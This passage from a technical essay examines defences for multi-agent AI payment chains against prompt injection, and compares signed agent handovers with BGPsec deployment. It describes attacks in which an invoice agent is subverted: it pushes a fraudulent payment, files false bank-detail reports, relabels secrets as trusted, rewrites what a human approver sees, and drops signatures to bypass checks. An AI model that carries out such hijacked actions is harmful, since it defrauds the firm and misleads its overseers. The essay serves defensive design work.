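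Multi-CaMeL covers chains in which each agent has one delegator, and Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without any rules about which data may go where. They acknowledge that it inherits a flaw from CaMeL that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identified. When untrusted data decides which branch of a program runs, the software can wrongly leave values assigned in that branch labelled as trusted.

Other recent designs carry labels between agents without fixing the plan in advance. *SafeFlow* (2026) copies the labels with every message and every retrieval from memory, and a model can't remove them by explaining why some data is safe. *Flowsh* (2026) stores labels with the files themselves, so they survive from one session to the next. That would help with the theft that Muruaga's gateway misses, as long as the later session opens the labelled file on a system that still enforces the labels. All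 such designs depend on monitoring every channel. In a test in *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), the enforcement software blocked a dangerous call by a second agent when the first agent's message had passed through the software, but the design doesn't cover messages that bypass it.

### The false report, and other companies' agents

In case 6, the invoice agent tells the planner that a supplier has changed its bank details. Under multi-CaMeL, the planner's program receives this report as a value from an untrusted source. The planning model has already written the program and doesn't read the report, so the report can't lead it to use its wider authority for something new. If the program includes a payment to a reported account, a rule on the account parameter can block the untrusted number. The report can still determine which of the program's existing steps run, such as paying now or waiting.

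Software outside the invoice agent has to attach the label, because a hijacked agent would label its own report as trusted. In some of the attacks that Tran-Truong and colleagues tried, the agent declared that the secret it was sending had no label. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, but if the planner's final answer repeats the false bank details, Alice may change the supplier's record herself. The answer should therefore tell her that the claim comes from an invoice.

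Labels become weaker when a result passes to another organisation's agent, because a label restricts only software that enforces it. Alice's firm can protect itself by treating all data from outside as untrusted, whatever its label. This applies even to data with a valid signature. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that an authenticated message may still contain malicious instructions. The drawback is that even a partner's honest answer can't be used to set a payee or an amount without a further check.

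Outgoing data is harder to protect. Once an invoice reaches a partner's agent, the firm can't stop that agent from dropping the list of permitted readers, so it should count the partner as a reader and check the list before sending the invoice. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a version of A2A for nuclear regulation in which every message between organisations has a sensitivity label and a shared host applies the rules for that label. This makes disclosures visible, but the host can't prevent an agent from writing too much into a message. The scheme also requires the organisations to agree on the rules beforehand. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) notes that without such an agreement, each company has only its own log, and neither log settles a dispute when the two conflict.

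### Checking the payment itself

None of this yet prevents the 4,900-dollar payment in case 2, which the firm doesn't owe. Composition limits don't help, because the legitimate task also requires reading an invoice and then paying it. Muruaga explicitly leaves the parameters of individual calls to other checks. CaMeL keeps the hostile text from adding steps, but the attacker needs only the payment step already in the plan. A rule that untrusted data may not set the payee or amount would stop the theft, but it would also block every legitimate payment, because real invoices are untrusted too.

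The payment therefore needs a check against something that the invoice's writer couldn't influence. Many accounts departments already match invoices with purchase orders and records of delivery. The payment system can do the same before it releases money:

1. It looks up an open purchase order for that supplier.
2. It confirms that the goods arrived and that the amount doesn't exceed what is still unpaid on the order.
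3. It takes the bank account from the firm's own supplier record, never from the request.
4. It reduces the unpaid amount, so that a second request for the same goods fails.

The 4,900-dollar payment fails at the first step. No agent in the chain must have permission to create orders or edit supplier records, because the attacker could then invent a debt and collect it. An accomplice with a genuine order could still be paid early, but not more than the firm owes.

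Developers have to build this check themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi cite an independent analysis which found that, by default, none of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit checks the actual values in a model's request before acting on it.

### Asking a person

Some payments, such as those for emergency repairs, have no purchase order, so Alice is usually asked to approve them. Her approval is useful only if it covers the exact payment. European rules for remote payments require the approval code to depend on the payee and the amount, so a change to either invalidates it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same principle to agents and adds that trusted software, not the agent, should write the description the approver reads.

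People who face many such requests stop reading them closely (approval fatigue). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic test, summarised by Hyrax, in which testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic was promoting it as the alternative to manual approval and so had an interest in the comparison.

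People may judge actions better from plain descriptions than from commands, which are hard to read. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3% of these extra actions (96 of 238). No real money was at stake, and the assistant was overeager, not hijacked. But the extra actions were openly described, whereas a payment to a familiar supplier would look normal.

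Letting people write their own rules in advance didn't help. Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Software developers seem to have similar trouble. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval.

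A firm should therefore use Alice's attention sparingly. The payment system can release payments that match an order and refuse those that contradict one without asking her. It can hold payments with no record and show them to her in a single list at the end of the hour, with the payee, the amount and the missing document for each. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests that they look harder at one substantial decision than at many small ones.

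Even then, Alice needs more evidence than the invoice, because a convincing false invoice can deceive her as easily as it deceives the agent. To check an unexplained charge of 4,900 dollars, she could ask the colleague who supposedly ordered the work, or call the supplier on a number the firm already had.

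## Why path security was rarely deployed, and whether agents differ

A signed path requires cooperation from every party that handles the route or the task, whereas a firm can check its own payments alone. BGPsec became a standard in 2017. In a report for APNIC in May 2025, SIDN Labs found no network using it in production, and in August 2026 Servillo and colleagues still called it "essentially undeployed". Over the same period, address holders signed ROAs for most IPv4 routes. Signed records of each handover between agents resemble BGPsec more than they resemble ROAs, so anyone planning to rely on them needs to know why BGPsec failed to spread.

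### Routers, certificates and computing cost

In May 2025, an operator who wanted to run BGPsec would have struggled to find the equipment. SIDN Labs knew of no hardware router that supported it. The five software routers that did were forks that developers had split from the main products two to ten years earlier. An operator also has to publish a certificate for its routers' signing keys, and none of the five regional registries offered this in their hosted repositories. RIPE NCC planned to add it by the end of June 2025. Until then, an operator had to run its own certificate software.

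SIDN Labs tested all 15 pairings of the five routers, including each router with itself. Twelve pairings exchanged signed routes. The other three all involved BIRD. Two routers closed the connection, and FRR crashed when it received BIRD's announcement. BIRD's BGPsec code was older than the standard, and the researchers had to patch it before it sent correctly formed announcements. Developers could probably fix such faults quickly if customers wanted BGPsec, so the poor compatibility looks more like a result of its lack of use than a cause.

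The computational load is more disputed. In 2024, Morris and colleagues called it a formidable obstacle because routers would need extra cryptographic processors, although they noted growing optimism among engineers. Servillo and colleagues now think modern routers can handle the cryptography. They consider operational complexity the bigger problem, since operators must keep the certificates, ROAs and provider lists correct, and small networks have few staff to do it.

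If every network signed, the router in Japan that measured the size of the routing system would have to check one signature for each network on each path, or about 5.1 million for a full set of IPv4 routes. Each signature takes up roughly 100 bytes, including the key identifier, so the router would need about 500 megabytes of storage for each neighbour that sent a full set. A new router could handle this, which supports the more recent view. But manufacturers have little reason to build and test a feature that almost no customer requests.

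### Where the signatures stop

A BGPsec router sends signatures only to neighbours that also run BGPsec. To every other neighbour it sends an ordinary route. Take the path from AS 64496 through AS 64497 and AS 64498 to AS 64499, and suppose that only AS 64498 has not adopted BGPsec:

1. AS 64496 signs the route and sends it to AS 64497.
2. AS 64497 checks the signature, but removes it before sending the route to AS 64498.
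3. AS 64498 passes AS 64499 an unsigned path with three networks in it.
4. The attacker, AS 64511, sends AS 64499 the false path "64511, 64496", also unsigned.
5. AS 64499 chooses the false path because it is shorter, unless its business relationships favour the other one.

AS 64499 can't refuse unsigned routes, because it would lose contact with every network that it can't reach through a path made up entirely of adopters. The attacker can therefore send an unsigned route that looks as though it came through networks that haven't upgraded, without having to forge a signature.

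A path is fully signed only if every network on it has adopted BGPsec, so a few non-adopters can leave many paths without full protection. If each network adopts with probability q, independently of the others, a path of five networks is fully signed with probability q⁵, which is 3% when half of all networks have adopted and 59% when 90% have. Real adopters would probably cluster, which would help, but the first ones would still gain little. For this reason, Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2013), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, doubted that security concerns alone would give networks enough incentive to start.

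Morris and colleagues measured the effect by simulating forged paths. With no BGPsec adoption, the attacker intercepted traffic from about 27% of networks. The figure barely changed when half of all networks used BGPsec, and at 99% adoption it was still about 22%. By the formula above, about 95% of five-network paths would be fully signed at that level, so missing signatures can't explain most of the remaining interceptions. Many routers must have selected the false route even though a signed one was available.

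Their own design, BGP-iSec, cut interceptions to about 3% at half adoption by changing two rules. Networks that don't support the signatures still pass them on, and every adopter publishes in the RPKI that it always signs. In the example, AS 64499 would find no signature from AS 64496 addressed to AS 64511 and would reject the false path, because the RPKI lists AS 64496 as always signing.

BGPsec's designers considered sending signatures this way but decided against it, because they feared that some networks would drop the unfamiliar data and that an overloaded router might sometimes be unable to sign. Morris and colleagues cite a study in which about 2% of networks seemed to drop an unknown field of this type. To handle overload, they propose that each adopter publish the hash of a secret random number. A network that has to stop signing reveals the number, and others check it against the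 hash. An attacker doesn't know the number, so it can't falsely announce that the network has stopped signing. Morris and colleagues' results come from their own simulations, and their design would still require networks to install new software.

### Where operators rank security

Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, explained why a router might prefer a false route to a signed one. They simulated attacks on a map of the internet from September 2012, with 39,056 networks, 73,442 links between customers and providers, and 62,129 links between peers. They assumed that every network already validated origins. In each attack, one network falsely claimed a direct link to another, as AS 64511 did. They counted how many of the remaining networks still chose a true route, and averaged the result over every pair of attacker and victim.

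Without any path security, at least 60% of networks chose a true route, mostly because the false path was longer.

A router in this model first compares routes by business relationship, preferring customers to peers and peers to providers. It then prefers shorter paths, and finally breaks any ties. An operator who adopts BGPsec must decide where in this order to prefer signed routes. The table combines the results for the three choices with a survey of 100 operators, 29 of whom gave no answer.

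| Rank of a signed route | Operators who would choose it | Most networks that could be on a true route | Largest gain over origin validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, above business relationships | 10% | About 100% | About 40 points |
| Second, above path length only | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| Third, as a tie-breaker | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

The upper limits apply no matter which networks adopt BGPsec. For each attack, the researchers identified the networks that would choose the false route regardless of what other networks deployed. When security ranks third, this group averages a quarter of all networks. It includes, for example, a network that receives the false route from a peer and the true one from a provider, because it will pick the peer's route even if the provider's is signed. Morris and colleagues found a similar figure, 22%, at 99% adoption, using the same ranking and a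 newer map of the internet.

Realistic gains are smaller. Slides on the same work by Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira report results with 56% of networks secured. The share of networks on true routes rose from a baseline of 53% by 25 percentage points when security ranked first, by 10 when it ranked second, and by 5 when it ranked third, which was the ranking operators liked best.

In one of their examples, AS 21740, a web-hosting company, has a direct, signed route to its provider, the large network Level 3. An attacker falsely claims to be directly connected to Level 3, and a four-step route through the attacker reaches AS 21740 from a peer. AS 21740 switches to the longer, false route because traffic through a peer costs less than traffic through a provider. The researchers call this a protocol downgrade attack. It works especially well against the largest networks, which most others reach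 through paid providers. When security ranks third, about 80% of networks choose the false route to such a victim, regardless of who has adopted BGPsec.

Adopting BGPsec can harm a neighbour. In an example from the slides, a network adopts BGPsec, ranks security second and switches to a signed route that is longer than its old one. This lengthens its neighbour's true path, so the neighbour chooses the attacker's shorter path. The number of networks on true routes falls from eight to seven, even though the number of secure networks rises from five to six. Lychev and colleagues found that such harm was less common than protection. They recommend that all networks rank security the same way, because if two neighbours rank it differently, a brief link failure can leave traffic stuck on an unintended path after the link recovers.

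Bush (2011), in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, objected to the model of business relationships when Gill and colleagues used it in an earlier version of their paper. He noted that several of the largest providers had preferred peers to customers for decades, and that networks often depart from the standard rules on passing routes along. Lychev and colleagues later repeated their simulations with operators who preferred short peer routes to longer customer routes. With 56% of networks secured and security ranked third, the gain stayed between 4 and 6 points. Adding more than 550,000 possible links between peers didn't change the overall pattern either. These tests address Bush's objection about peer preference better than his objection about the rules on passing routes along.

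### Adopting BGPsec link by link

However, networks can adopt BGPsec one link at a time. Two neighbours can turn it on for the connection between them, then a third can join, and signatures protect every path that stays within the group. A cloud company and a large access provider that exchange most of their traffic directly would not have to wait for the rest of the internet. APNIC also notes that the routing engineer Job Snijders sees potential for BGPsec, combined with ROAs and ASPA, in the next generation of routers.

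A proof by Lychev and colleagues supports part of this argument. If security ranks first in route selection, a network that normally has a signed route to a destination will keep using a signed route during an attack, provided the attacker isn't on the original route. This holds no matter how few networks have adopted BGPsec.

But direct neighbours gain the least from signatures. The true path between them contains one network and a forged path contains at least two, so a router will usually choose the true path even without signatures. Signatures matter when the false route comes through a more profitable relationship, but only if the operator puts security ahead of profit. Operators can adopt signatures link by link, but that doesn't give most of them a reason to start.

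Servillo and colleagues describe the underlying problem as individual costs and collective benefits. An operator pays for its own routers, certificates and staff, but whether its traffic arrives safely depends on distant networks' choices. They conclude that designers should treat partial deployment as normal. In their account, systems with stronger guarantees than today's failed to catch on, while use of ROAs and ASPA grew because networks could adopt them gradually.

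### Signing inside one firm

Most of these obstacles shrink when one firm runs the whole delegation chain. Computing time is the clearest example. The broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built needed about 2.6 microseconds to check a request and 5.4 to issue a narrower token. Ten handovers and ten checks would take 80 microseconds, while a single call to a language model takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. Their figures come from a laptop and leave out network delays, and their tokens use HMACs, which take much less computation than public-key signatures. But even the co-signed records that Liu and Yu tested added little to the time a model needs for a task.

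Dantuluri and Sundi expect the main burden to be running the broker and the system that gives each agent an identity. Servillo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about routers, so signatures that take little compute remove only part of the burden.

Agents also don't need new hardware, and developers can change their software quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the Model Context Protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated builds probably account for many of these, so the number doesn't show how many agents run the latest version. The A2A project has development kits in six programming languages, and Ghumare notes that the JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did. The kits can communicate with agents that still use version 0.3.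 Old and new versions will therefore coexist for some time, though for months or years rather than the decades router engineers expect.

A more important difference is who benefits from deployment. AS 64496 can sign every route it announces and still lose traffic because a distant router prefers a false path. Alice's firm owns the payment system, pays for the checks and keeps the money they save. It can also reject every unsigned request from the first day, since only its own agents should be sending payment orders. If the firm forgets to upgrade an agent, that agent stops working and somebody notices.

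Central upgrades of this kind already happen for access to tools. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an extension to the Model Context Protocol that lets an organisation decide through its login system which tool servers its staff can use. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are adopting it. The extension doesn't record handovers between agents, so it shows only that firms can manage authorisation centrally. Its main selling point is that users don't need a separate consent prompt for every server. Signed handovers offer no comparable convenience, so a firm would have to want them for security or for its auditors.

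### Unsigned requests between companies

Chains that cross company boundaries face the same problems as routing. If half of all companies sign handovers, a chain through three independent companies has a one-in-eight chance of being fully signed. Setting up the connections also takes work. AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, says in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that somebody has to register each agent with each partner's authorisation server, exchange a secret and keep the record up to date. A firm with three agents and twenty partners would need 60 registrations. A draft standard called Client ID Metadata Documents would avoid these registrations by letting an agent identify itself with a web address where it publishes its keys.

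Suppose Alice's firm uses an outside company's payment agent. The company accepts signed delegation records, but it also accepts ordinary tokens from customers that haven't upgraded. The subverted invoice agent can send its ordinary token without the record. The company assumes the customer hasn't upgraded and skips the path checks. As with the false route sent to AS 64499, the attacker succeeds by leaving something out.

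Current deployments suggest that many companies would accept the unsigned request. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live servers that offer tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). More than 40% required no authentication, though some of those may be harmless because they offer only public information. The researchers also tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the changes. Brennenstuhl, in *Agent authorization, on the record*, has begun to track this by comparing 39 public servers with 23 requirements, and had results for 611 of the 897 combinations by 3 November 2026.

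The Model Context Protocol already prevents silent fallback in two other places. One involves PKCE, a check that stops a thief from redeeming a stolen login code. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to refuse to continue if the authorisation server doesn't state that it supports PKCE. Routers that applied such a strict rule to BGPsec would lose most of their routes.

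The other rule is more forgiving. A field called "iss" names the authorisation server that answered a login request, so that a malicious server can't trick the client into handing over a code from an honest one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the client's response to a missing field depend on what the server has promised:

| Has the server stated that it sends the field? | Is the field there? | What the client does |
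|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the expected server |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the expected server |
| No | No | Continues |

The second row prevents a downgrade, and the fourth keeps older servers working until a later version makes the field compulsory. BGP-iSec similarly treats a missing signature from a known adopter as an attack. Companies could apply the same principle to delegation records. Alice's firm would publish a statement that its agents always sign, and the payment company would reject unsigned requests in the firm's name while still serving older customers. The statement has to come from somewhere the invoice agent can't edit, such as the firm's authorisation server.

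Unlike a router, an enforcement point can also accept an unsigned request but give it less authority, for example by allowing a price query but not a payment. A router that refuses an unsigned route may lose its only connection to a destination, while a payment company can refuse one action and still keep the customer.

Commercial pressure could still weaken the rule. If a planner compares outside agents by price and speed and uses signed records only to break ties, it will often choose an unsigned agent, as AS 21740 chose the cheaper route. Nobody has measured how companies rank price, speed and signed records when they pick agents, but the survey of network operators is a reason to expect that many will put security last, at least until a large customer or an insurer requires signatures.

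### What agent frameworks and protocols provide

Dantuluri and Sundi assess existing systems most directly, in a paper dated 31 August 2026. They list eight requirements: authority that investigators can trace to a person, narrower scope at each hop, tokens bound to their holder, short lifetimes, replacement of old keys, quick revocation, a tamper-evident log, and decisions made outside the model. They looked for these in the default settings of three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and in the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol.

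LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements. The researchers tested LangGraph by running a scripted agent, whose out-of-scope tool calls went through. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of the Model Context Protocol. The protocol fully met one requirement, short token lifetimes, and partly met several others, but did nothing to narrow scope at each hop. The partial grades are less reliable, because two of the paper's tables conflict on whether the protocol partly covers key replacement, revocation and logging.

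The frameworks aren't presented as authorisation systems, and a developer can add the missing checks. The result therefore describes the frameworks' default behaviour, not the systems that careful firms run. For LangGraph, the result matches the independent analysis that Dantuluri and Sundi cite.

They also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all of them with one shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 with their broker. The average is that low because the test gave each sub-agent exactly the authority its task needed. A real planner that can't predict what the invoice agent will need would grant more authority. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model.

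The current Model Context Protocol and A2A specifications both have rules about authorisation, but neither requires a signed record of the chain:

| Matter | Model Context Protocol, July 2026 | A2A, version 1.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising requests | Optional, with OAuth recommended for web connections | Required for every operation on a task, under rules that each agent sets |
| Passing credentials along | A server must not pass on a client's token | Credentials should bypass the agents in between |
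| Record of earlier agents | Not required | Not required |
| Narrower scope at each hop | Not required | Not required |
| Missing permission | The client asks for a wider token | The agent pauses the task and asks up the chain |

Model Context Protocol ties each token to one server, which must reject tokens meant for any other. If that server needs a second service, it must obtain a separate token. This rules out the shared credential that Dantuluri and Sundi modelled. But the protocol doesn't require the new token to include a reference to the old one, so the second service may have no way to trace the request to Alice.

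The rule for missing permissions also works against attenuation. When a server refuses a request, the client should ask for a token that combines the missing permissions with all those it requested before. An agent that can already read files and now needs to write one asks for both permissions. Keeping the earlier permissions avoids breaking the agent's other work, and the user may have to approve the change. But over a long task the token can accumulate every permission the agent has needed, and an attacker who hijacks the agent late in the task gets all of them.

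In A2A version 1.0, released in March 2026, an agent that lacks a permission can, by contrast, stop mid-task and mark the task as needing authorisation. If the agent above can't grant this, it pauses its own task and passes the request upward until the request reaches a person. According to AGNTCY, the specification by design doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The specification also has no standard way to tie a credential to one task.

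This arrangement has a weakness if the invoice agent is subverted. When the payment agent needs approval, its request goes through the invoice agent and then the planner before reaching Alice. The request describes the action in ordinary text, which the invoice agent could rewrite. Ghumare explains that credentials should travel outside the chain because every agent in it could otherwise read them. The description Alice approves should also bypass the chain, so that no agent in it can alter what she sees.

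A2A requests also don't name the requested operation. The receiving agent infers it from the text of the message, so software that checks messages between agents has no field to compare with a list of permitted actions. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation and the resource. The receiver would treat the declaration only as a further limit, because a hijacked sender could otherwise declare authority it doesn't have. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

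### Drafts with working-group support

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so a draft's existence is weak evidence of its prospects. An IETF working group that adopts a draft takes over the text and intends to finish it, although the text may still change a great deal. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the OAuth group held a series of online meetings in September 2026, with more planned for October, on whether its old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. She cautions that the proposals discussed are at different stages and that discussion doesn't amount to acceptance.

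Two months later, the standards work was still fragmented. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists one adopted draft on agents: the AI Identity Management System, which belongs to a group that works on identities for software. Two other proposals, neither of them a working-group draft, are both called AAuth but take different approaches. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's version would extend OAuth. Dick Hardt's has become an input to work at another standards body, the OpenID Foundation.

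The OAuth group has adopted some related drafts, including Client ID Metadata Documents, which the Model Context Protocol already recommends for clients that have no earlier registration with a server. Another draft defines transaction tokens, which carry a fixed record of a request's context between services, but only within a single trust domain, such as one company's systems. Neither draft requires each agent to sign its handover to the next.

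The delegation record that Liu and colleagues proposed covers handovers between companies. They submitted it as individuals in June 2026, and that version expires on 8 December 2026. For now, a company that wants signed handovers must agree on a format with each partner, and may have to replace that format when a standard arrives.
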